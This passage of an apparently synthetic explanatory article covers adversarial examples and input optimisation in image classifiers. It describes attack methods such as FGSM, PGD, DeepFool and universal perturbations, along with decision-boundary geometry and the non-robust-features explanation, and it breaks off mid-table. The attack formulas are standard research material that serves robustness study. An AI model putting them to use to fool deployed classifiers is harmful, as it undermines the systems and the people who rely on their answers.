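# Adversarial examples and input optimisation as ways to understand neural networks

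## What does it mean to probe a network through its inputs?

Adversarial examples and input optimisation are two ways of studying a trained neural network by varying its inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would give the same answer as before, but the network gives a different one. Input optimisation is the broader practice of searching for an input that makes a chosen quantity in the network large, small or equal to a target. Researchers have run such searches since the 1980s to find out what a network responds to and where its answers change.

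A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class. A language model takes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and returns a score for every token that might come next. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the scores on known examples. When training ends, the network is a fixed function from pixels or tokens to scores.

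An input-space probe is any method that studies a trained network by changing or constructing its inputs while the weights stay fixed. Training does the reverse, adjusting the weights while the examples stay fixed, but the machinery is nearly the same. Training relies on backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the result to compute how a small change in each weight would affect it. Extended to the input layer, the same algorithm computes the effect of a small change in each pixel. Zemel, in *COMS 4995 Lecture 7*, tells students that the ordinary training set-up could always have supplied this quantity, but they had never used it. Input-space probes produce a picture or a piece of text, which a person can at least look at, whereas a layer's internal activity is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers.

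### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A logit is the raw score a classifier gives a class before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, for example, logits of 3 and 2 give the first class a probability of 73%, and so do logits of −7 and −8. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images that raise a class's logit, because a search for images that raise its probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' logits. They also tried maximising the probability and got poor pictures. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) chose the logit for the same reason, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

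The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. Cross it and the answer changes.

The input gradient is the vector that says how fast a chosen quantity of the network changes as each input value changes. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it has 150,528 entries. Close to a given image $x_0$, a score $S$ behaves roughly like a linear function with that gradient as its slope:

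$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + g \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad g = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The size of a change to an input depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value. A perturbation budget is the largest change a researcher permits, in a stated norm. The choice of norm matters a lot because an L-infinity budget of 0.01 lets every pixel change by 0.01 at once, while an L2 budget of 0.01 limits the combined change across all pixels to a distance of 0.01.

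The quantity under study can be a final score or the activation (output value) of a unit, meaning a single neuron or a single channel of a layer. It can also concern a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers often assume a feature is a direction in activation space, which is a weighted mix of many units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave an early reason to study directions. They collected the test images that most strongly activated single units and those that most strongly activated random mixtures of units, and found that the images in both kinds of set seemed equally related to one another. They judged the images by eye, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but it counts against the idea that single units are the natural thing to probe.

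A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many parts, only a few of which are active on any one input. Each part, called a latent, is a direction in activation space whose strength varies from input to input.

### Three problems in one form

Most input optimisation fits a single template. Write $\Phi(x)$ for whatever part of the network the researcher is watching, and look for

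$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \ell(\Phi(x)) + \lambda R(x)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the network's response is from the desired one. The regulariser $R$ penalises unacceptable inputs, such as those too far from a starting picture or those that look nothing like a photograph, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) used this form, with one algorithm and nearly the same parameters throughout, for several tasks that earlier work had treated separately.

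One job is to find the smallest change that alters the answer. Szegedy and colleagues put it as a constrained problem. For an image $x_0$ and a wrong label $l$, find the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_0 + r) = l, \quad x_0 + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $f$ returns the predicted label and the last condition keeps the pixel values legal. Here $R$ is the distance from $x_0$. Nothing in the formula guarantees an adversarial example. If the shortest $r$ turns a cat into something that people also take for a dog, the network has done nothing odd. The solution is an adversarial example only when $r$ is too small to change a person's answer.

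Activation maximisation drops the starting image and asks which input makes a unit, latent or logit as large as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wrote it as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x)$$

with $h$ the unit's activation and $\rho$ a fixed length for the input. Without some such limit the search could often raise the activation just by making the input bigger. The image or text that comes out is a feature visualisation.

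The remaining problem, representation inversion, starts from activations inside the network and works back to an input. The researcher records the activations $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$ that a real image $x_0$ produces, then searches for an input that reproduces them, without using the image itself. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) uses the squared distance $\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2$ as the loss, divided by $\|\Phi_0\|^2$ to control its scale. Where the reconstructions differ from one another, the layer has discarded information.

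Some writers call this family of methods inverse optimisation, which can be confused with an established field of operations research that has the same name. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews that field. Its researchers start from decisions and infer an objective, or a set of constraints, that would make those decisions optimal. For example, they might use the routes drivers take to infer how drivers weigh tolls against time. In network probing, the researcher specifies the objective at the start and searches for the input.

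### A network with two inputs

All three problems have exact answers for the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2$$

We can read $f$ as the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, so the network classifies an input as A when $f$ is positive, and the decision boundary is the line $f = 0$. The input gradient of $f$ is $(2, -1)$ everywhere. At the input $(1, 1)$, $f$ equals 1, so the network classifies it as A.

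The smallest change in Euclidean distance moves directly against the gradient. A step of $-t(2, -1)$ lowers the score by $5t$, so $t = 0.2$ reaches the boundary, at $(0.6, 1.2)$. The distance is the score divided by the length of the gradient, $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.447$. Under the L-infinity norm, both inputs can move by the full amount, so the score falls by 3 for each unit of movement. A change of one third in each input then reaches the boundary, at $(0.667, 1.333)$.

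Suppose we maximise the score over inputs of L2 length 1. The best input points along the gradient. It is $(2, -1)/\sqrt{5}$, or about $(0.894, -0.447)$, and its score is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$. Erhan and colleagues take a unit's activation to be its summed input, before any non-linear step, and note that the best input for any unit in a network's first layer is likewise proportional to the unit's weights. A researcher could therefore find the best input for a first-layer unit from its weights, without a search.

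Inversion has no single answer even here. The inputs that score 1 form the whole line $x_2 = 2x_1 - 1$, which contains $(1, 1)$ but also $(0, -1)$ and $(100, 199)$, because moving along $(1, 2)$ doesn't change the score. Gradient descent on the squared error will find a point on the line that depends on where it starts. Starting at $(0, 0)$ leads to $(0.4, -0.2)$, and starting at $(2, 0)$ leads to $(0.8, 0.6)$. Adding a regulariser that penalises long inputs, and shrinking its weight towards zero, makes the solution approach $(0.4, -0.2)$ wherever the descent starts. That point also scores 1, but it is a result of the choice of regulariser and is not the $(1, 1)$ that produced the original score.

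The example also shows how the template can fail to change the answer. Suppose the researcher looks for the smallest change by minimising $f(x)^2 + \lambda\|x - x_0\|_2^2$, which penalises scores far from zero and inputs far from $(1, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the minimum is at about $(0.667, 1.167)$, where the score is still 0.167 and the answer is still A. For every positive $\lambda$ the solution stops short of the boundary. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, objected to earlier inversion work for this reason and made the required output a hard constraint. Szegedy and colleagues kept a weighted sum but searched for a weight at which the label changes.

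### From the example to real networks

A common type of neural network is built from ReLU units, each of which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) explains that such a network is exactly linear, plus a constant, on any region of input space where the same units are switched on. The network can therefore have many slopes, whereas a linear function has only one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, and each region tends to be small.

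So the arithmetic above holds only until the search leaves the region. If the score is instead $2\max(x_1, 0) - x_2$ and the search starts from $(0.2, -0.5)$, the starting score is 0.9 and the gradient is still $(2, -1)$. Extrapolating from that gradient puts the nearest boundary point at $(-0.16, -0.32)$, a distance of 0.402. But the slope changes where $x_1$ reaches zero, so the score at $(-0.16, -0.32)$ is actually 0.32. The nearest boundary point is $(0, 0)$, at distance 0.539. In practice a search takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each, but it may still settle on a local optimum.

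The severity of this problem varies. Erhan and colleagues expected difficulty because a unit in the third layer is a highly non-convex function of the input. They ran the search from nine random starting images and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. Their networks were small by later standards and trained on handwritten digits and 12-by-12 patches of natural images, so the result may not hold for other networks.

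Non-uniqueness carries over to neural networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) took the 1,000 numbers that an image classifier computes just before its softmax and recovered five visibly different images from them, all practically equivalent to the network. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) lists what can go wrong when inverting a network: a solution may not exist, it may not be unique, and it may change greatly when the target changes slightly. The usual remedy is regularisation, which has the drawback seen in the example.

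Random changes take less computation than a search, but small ones are unlikely to cross even a nearby boundary when a network has many inputs. In the two-input example, a step in a random direction, twice as long as the shortest one needed, crosses the boundary a third of the time. With 150,528 inputs and an equally flat boundary, the chance is practically nil, because almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. Fleuret tested this on a real classifier in the lecture notes *Optimizing inputs*. Gradient steps that changed one photograph by about 1% of its L2 length changed the answer from "Weimaraner" to "sundial". A thousand random changes of twice the adversarial size altered no labels. A network can therefore pass a test with random noise even when a boundary is very close to the input.

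### Early history

Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, took a much simplified version of NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech, and ran it backwards so that it tried to spell words from their sounds. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, arrived at the method independently and proposed using it to examine networks and test their reliability. According to *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2024), their 1990 follow-up found that networks which classified new handwritten digits well often failed to reject random patterns. In a 1992 Usenet post headed "Re: Network Inversion", Linden wrote that inversion easily produces counterexamples very near the class boundaries, and that a person could label these and add them to the training set to move the boundary. Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form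 Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, had proposed calculating the inverse directly, but Linden doubted this would work because so many inputs share one output. In 1999, Lu and colleagues defined the "inversion nearest the reference point", which is the same smallest-change problem that became famous in 2013. Erhan and colleagues named activation maximisation in 2009 and applied it to hidden units. In December 2013, two papers applied these ideas to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Simonyan and colleagues generated images for whole object classes, while Szegedy and colleagues found that a barely visible change could make a classifier label almost any photograph an ostrich, and named such inputs adversarial examples.

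## What do adversarial examples show about decision boundaries?

An adversarial example shows that a decision boundary crosses the straight line between the original image and the altered one, because the two images lie on opposite sides of it. How close the boundary comes to the original image is harder to determine, and the answer depends on the search method. Some methods try to change the label within a fixed perturbation budget, while others look for the shortest change that reaches the boundary and measure its length.

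### Searching within a budget

The simplest budgeted search takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It works on the loss $J$, the number that training pushes down, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. FGSM computes the input gradient of the loss, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

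$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another. If the score is linear, changing every pixel by the full amount in its most damaging direction does at least as much damage as any other change within the budget.

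Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and a linear classifier gives each pixel a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means class A, a negative score means class B, and the image scores 0.3. If we lower every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.004 and raise every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, each change takes only 0.00004 off the score. Together, the 10,000 changes lower the score by 0.4 to −0.1, so the answer becomes class B. A change of 0.004 is about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

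If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift (the standard deviation) is $0.00004 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.004$, which is smaller than the aligned shift by a factor of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. Changing the answer would take a shift of 0.3, or 75 standard deviations. For the typical shift to be that large, each pixel would have to change by 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range.

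Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People read the altered digits without difficulty, even though pixels could change by a quarter of their range, because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon = 0.1$ gave an error rate of 87.15%.

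*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks are not linear between the original image and the altered one. The two images lie in different linear regions, and there is significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. A gradient computed at the original image may therefore become inaccurate before the step ends. Researchers still disagree about why the boundary lies so close to the original image.

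Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore took many smaller steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. Their search, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted changes. The part inside the large brackets is an FGSM step of size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back within the budget. Under an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, it resets any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value. A run can start from a random point within the budget, and researchers often repeat it from several. (The loss goes up, despite the name. PGD is gradient descent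 on the negative of the loss.)

If the loss has many local peaks, a search like this could get stuck on a poor one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles, so damaging changes lie in a great many directions around these images. Some of the perturbations pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them.

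PGD searches for a change within a fixed budget that alters an image's label. If it finds one, the decision boundary lies within that budget. If it doesn't, such a change may still exist. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the search might miss isolated higher peaks in the loss, and it can also fail because the gradients are uninformative. The results over a test set can be summarised as a percentage. For example, one CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist such changes kept 46% accuracy against their strongest searches. That figure depends on the budget, and it doesn't show how far the images that were still classified correctly were from the boundary.

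### Estimating the distance

For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. In the two-input example, the length of this change was 0.447. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) adapts the formula to real networks. It treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, each step moves towards the nearest approximate boundary. Finally, DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2%, because the search often stops exactly on the boundary.

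For the score $2\max(x_1, 0) - x_2$ from the previous section, DeepFool finds a boundary point that is not the closest one. The first jump from $(0.2, -0.5)$ stops short of the boundary, at $(-0.16, -0.32)$. The slope there is $(0, -1)$, so the second jump reaches the boundary at $(-0.16, 0)$. This point is 0.616 from the starting point, while the nearest boundary point is 0.539 away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find the minimum. Any point it finds on the far side still gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, whereas an extrapolation made without reaching the boundary can be too high or too low.

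In practice DeepFool needed fewer than three jumps. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations as a percentage of the image's length for DeepFool, FGSM and the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues.

| Network and images | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 39% | 12% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
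| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 3.9% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | not reported |

The L2 comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, which adds up to a large L2 distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one $\epsilon$ for all the images, just large enough to change 90% of the labels. When they measured in the L-infinity norm instead, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. On ImageNet, an average change of only 0.2% or 0.3% was enough to alter the label.

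A bad estimate of the distance to the decision boundary can lead to a wrong conclusion about a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and measured its robustness during this training with both DeepFool and FGSM. The FGSM estimates exaggerated the effect of the extra training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data.

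Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, searched directly for the boundary point nearest to an image. They call any point on the boundary a flip point. To find the closest one, they minimise its distance from the image while requiring that the two competing classes have equal softmax outputs and that no other class scores higher. The problem is non-convex, so they ran several solvers. These almost always ended at the same point, and an interior-point solver found a closer one for fewer than 5% of images. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the points are the closest.

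Their small network had 12 hidden layers and separated ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers that summarise each image instead of its pixels. For one image, a search that maximised the wrong answer within an L2 budget of 0.5 ended at a distance of 0.494, although the closest flip point was at 0.178. For another image, the closest flip point was at 2.14, so a search with the same budget would have failed and given no further information. A budgeted search maximises the loss within its limit, so the length of the change it returns mostly reflects the budget.

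Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also checked the shortcut of estimating the distance to the boundary by dividing the score by the length of its gradient. It underestimated distances below 0.01 by a factor of about two, and larger ones by a factor that sometimes reached 20 or more. But following the gradient direction until the label changed gave distances averaging only 1.06 times the true minimum. The direction was often well off, but this adds little distance when the boundary is flat, where a search that starts 19 degrees off course travels only 6% too far. The method failed for 7% of the images because the path left the range of legal pixel values before it reached a boundary. In an earlier paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019), they reported that the distance to the closest flip point was a much more reliable guide to whether an answer was correct than the softmax score.

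### Worst-case noise against random noise

The factor of 100 in the 10,000-pixel example is a case of a general rule. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered searches confined to a random subspace, meaning that the change must be a mixture of $m$ randomly chosen patterns. With $d$ input values in all, a random subspace contains about $m/d$ of the squared length of the gradient. The slope available to the search is therefore smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{m/d}$, and for a linear classifier the shortest change that reaches the boundary is longer by the inverse:

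$$\|r_{\text{subspace}}\|_2 \approx \sqrt{d/m} \; \|r_{\text{worst case}}\|_2$$

With a single random pattern, $m = 1$ and the factor is $\sqrt{d}$, about 400 for an ImageNet network. With ten patterns it drops to roughly 120. Noise can therefore be almost entirely random and still cause a misclassification, provided a search can choose how to mix a few random patterns. Fawzi and colleagues built one perturbation entirely from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different sizes and positions. It changed the network's answer to "pineapple", although the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

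They proved that the rule also holds for non-linear networks if the boundary between each pair of nearby classes is flat enough. They then tested it on four networks, two of them trained on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the smallest change within a random subspace that altered the classification with the smallest such change in any direction. If the subspace has a hundredth as many dimensions as the image, the change within the subspace should be ten times as long. For VGG-19, an ImageNet network, it was 10.4 times as long. Across all four networks and every subspace size, the average ratio was within 10% of the prediction.

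There is less evidence for single random directions. The table of measurements stops at subspaces with one hundredth of the dimensions. The flatness condition gets stricter as the subspace shrinks, and Fawzi and colleagues judged it only from two-dimensional slices of the boundary, where it was met down to about a thousandth of the dimensions. They did show that random noise had to be plainly visible before it changed the label of one photograph of a cauliflower. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derived the same $\sqrt{d}$ scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise on linear classifiers and reported that his bounds accurately predict the behaviour of deep image classifiers. The rule also fits Fleuret's failure to alter any label with random changes.

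### How curved the boundary is

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) studied the decision boundaries of two convolutional networks near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they found the nearest boundary point and calculated the curvature there in every direction along the boundary. The boundary was almost flat in most directions but curved noticeably in a few.

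The curved directions were largely the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions around 100 training images, extracted the ones they had in common, and found that the boundary also curved along these near images they hadn't used. The most curved of them look like small striped patches. They then measured how much of the length of different image changes lies within the first 200 shared directions. The share was 25% for a random change, as expected for 200 directions out of 3,072. For adversarial perturbations it was 64% in one network and 60% in the other, and for the difference between two random images it was only about 10%. About 40% of an adversarial perturbation's squared length therefore lies in 6.5% of the dimensions. They also tested one network with noise and found it far more sensitive to noise inside these 200 directions than outside them.

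Yousefzadeh and O'Leary reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that their network's boundaries are "far from linear". Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. A poor first-order estimate of distance is weak evidence about the boundary's shape. If a network's score were the cube of a linear score, its boundary would be flat, yet dividing the score by the size of its gradient would give a third of the true distance. Their better evidence comes from straight lines between pairs of flip points. If the boundary were flat, the two classes would stay tied along the whole line, but their plots show that they don't. However, such a line can cross a large part of the input space, whereas Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature at a single point next to each image. A boundary can easily be flat at close range and bend over longer distances. The networks also differed, so I would not generalise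 either result to all neural networks.

### One perturbation for most images

Shared directions suggest that a single perturbation might change the network's label for many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such perturbations by going through 10,000 training images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, added it, and scaled the total back down if it exceeded a size limit. They made several passes through the images, until the perturbation changed the labels of enough of them.

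"Universal adversarial perturbations" tested fixed patterns on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, none of which were used to compute the patterns. Each of six networks had its own pattern, which altered pixel values by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale and changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of that network's labels. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

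If the boundaries near different photographs had faced in unrelated directions, no single small pattern could have crossed so many of them. A universal perturbation does have to be longer than one tailored to a single image. In the L2 version of the experiment, one pattern limited to about 4% of an average image's length changed 85.6% of CaffeNet's labels. DeepFool's tailored perturbations for CaffeNet averaged 0.27%, so the universal one was roughly 15 times as long, though the two papers may scale their images differently. By the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, random noise would have to be about as long as the image itself to change a label.

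There is also more than one universal direction. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images and repeated the search, they got patterns that looked alike but were almost at right angles to one another. A pattern made for one network changed between 39% and 74% of the labels on each of the others. GoogLeNet assigned most of the altered images to a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guess that these classes take up large regions of the space of images, but did not measure the regions.

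### The regions on either side

These distances describe only the immediate surroundings of an image, and they are consistent with two very different overall layouts. The inputs that a network labels "ostrich" might form one huge region whose boundary runs close to most photographs, or they might form a great many separate regions, with adversarial examples in the tiny ones.

In their 2017 paper, Fawzi and colleagues tested whether inputs with the same label belong to one connected region by looking for paths between them that stay inside it. They first checked the straight line between two inputs. If the label changed along the way, they moved the midpoint back into the correct region by the shortest route and repeated the process on each half. On CaffeNet, they tried 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, 1,000 pairs that included an adversarial example, and 1,000 pairs that included random noise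 altered until it received the right label. They found a path every time. An image that the network wrongly labels "ostrich" therefore appears to belong to the same region as images of real ostriches. The check only samples points along each path, so it could miss a very thin gap in the region.

These regions are connected but not convex. A mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually lost it. Similarly, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that 89% of the straight lines between pairs of correctly labelled ship images stayed within the ship region, and that chains of those lines connected all the images.

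Researchers often draw such regions by taking a plane through image space and colouring each point by its label. Fawzi and colleagues chose a plane containing two images of the same class and the shortest adversarial perturbation of the first. The straight line between the images passed through four other classes, but a path free to leave the plane avoided all four. A plane shows only two of perhaps 150,000 dimensions, so areas with the same label that look separate in such a plot may be connected outside it.

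The distances and curvatures above come from work of 2014 to 2019 on convolutional and fully connected networks. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) asked whether decision regions have holes. Their six ImageNet networks include two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which process an image as a collection of patches. Four images with the same label, joined by paths like those of Fawzi and colleagues, make a closed loop. If the region has no hole there, it should be possible to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the region. Swaminathan and Akgün laid a mesh across each loop and used a DeepFool-like step to move any mesh point with the wrong label back into the region. They divided the mesh more finely until every piece of the mesh either passed a label check or was smaller than about half a brightness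 level per pixel.

The procedure filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each network. The first, undivided surface was already good enough in 41.5% of cases for Swin-T and 27.9% for ViT-B/16, compared with 6.5% for DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network. Swaminathan and Akgün warn against attributing this difference to architecture, because each network had its own set of images. They also tested the procedure on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill the loop when the hole's radius was at least as large as the resolution limit, but missed the hole when the radius was half that or less. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes, they filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights, whose scores they had to adjust to get a usable variety of labels. Networks therefore probably don't automatically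 have regions in which every loop can be filled.

A decision region can be in one piece, without holes, and still have a boundary that passes within a fraction of a brightness level of most photographs in it.

### Distance without a reason

You can't tell from an image's distance to the boundary which property of the image the network used. In the 10,000-pixel example, the L2 distance is 0.3 because the score is 0.3 and the list of weights has length 1. Rearranging the plus and minus signs doesn't change that length. One classifier might have its positive weights in a block over an animal's ear, while another has them scattered across the image. An image that scores 0.3 on both is equally far from both boundaries.

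The direction of the shortest change carries more information than its length, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary propose using the direction to find the most influential features. In an image, though, the direction is a list of thousands of pixel changes, which a person may not be able to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the optimal perturbation for their linear classifier of 3s and 7s, a case where FGSM is exact. They noted that people would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

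## Why can a tiny perturbation change the answer?

Researchers have offered many explanations for adversarial examples, and three are specific enough to test. The first, the linear explanation, is that a perturbation works because thousands of tiny effects add up. The second is that adversarial examples come from patterns in the data that really do predict the label, but that people can't see and a slight change can reverse. More recently, researchers have traced some adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The explanations differ on what a perturbation contains, and therefore on what we can learn by looking at one.

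### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas researchers had earlier suspected extreme non-linearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. With an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, a perturbation can raise a unit's summed input by up to $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget for each pixel stays the same as images get larger, so the total effect can grow in proportion to $n$. The 10,000-pixel example illustrated this with $\epsilon = 0.004$ and $m = 0.01$.

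Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts, such as ReLU units, because these are easier to train. Engineers also tune sigmoid networks so that the units mostly operate in the near-linear range between the two extremes where they flatten out.

Some of the evidence comes from a classifier with no hidden layers, which mislabelled 99.9% of MNIST digits altered with FGSM. Depth can't be the cause of those errors. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed one digit by varying amounts $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction and plotted the logits of a deep network. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. The answer should have kept switching back and forth if adversarial examples were tiny pockets scattered through the input space.

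For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only near a particular point. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper models they tried with enough of this kind of resistance couldn't fit their training data. Averaging over twelve networks didn't help much either, as the ensemble still got 91.1% of digits wrong when the attack targeted all of it.

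*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* claims to falsify the assumption behind this account, because an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions. This claim seems too strong. A path can cross many regions while the slope barely changes, so the number of regions doesn't show how well a linear approximation predicts the score. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raised better objections in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They pointed to adversarial examples that violate local linearity, and to earlier work in which less linear classifiers were no more robust.

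The formula also leaves out the size of the score that the perturbation has to overcome. If half the weights in the 10,000-pixel classifier are positive, an image that is white at every positive weight and black at every negative one would score 50, and a worst-case change of 0.004 per pixel would lower that by at most 0.4. The image in the example was vulnerable because it scored only 0.3. A linear classifier with many inputs is therefore fragile only when the scores of ordinary images are small compared with the total weight on the pixels, and the linear account doesn't explain why training should lead to that.

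### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They define a feature more broadly than most interpretability researchers do, as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one, whether or not a network represents it. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

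$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to $x$. A useful, non-robust feature passes the usefulness test, but an attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, robust or not. On this account, responding to a faint pattern isn't a mistake, because the pattern carries information about the class.

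To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and used it to alter every training image. For each image, they picked a target class, ran PGD until the network gave that class a high probability, and relabelled the image as that class. The L2 budget was 0.5, a typical change of about two brightness levels per input value, so a photograph of an aeroplane still looked like an aeroplane, but its label might now be "automobile". They then trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

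They chose the targets at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they gave each class the label of the next class in the list. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "fish".

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
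| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

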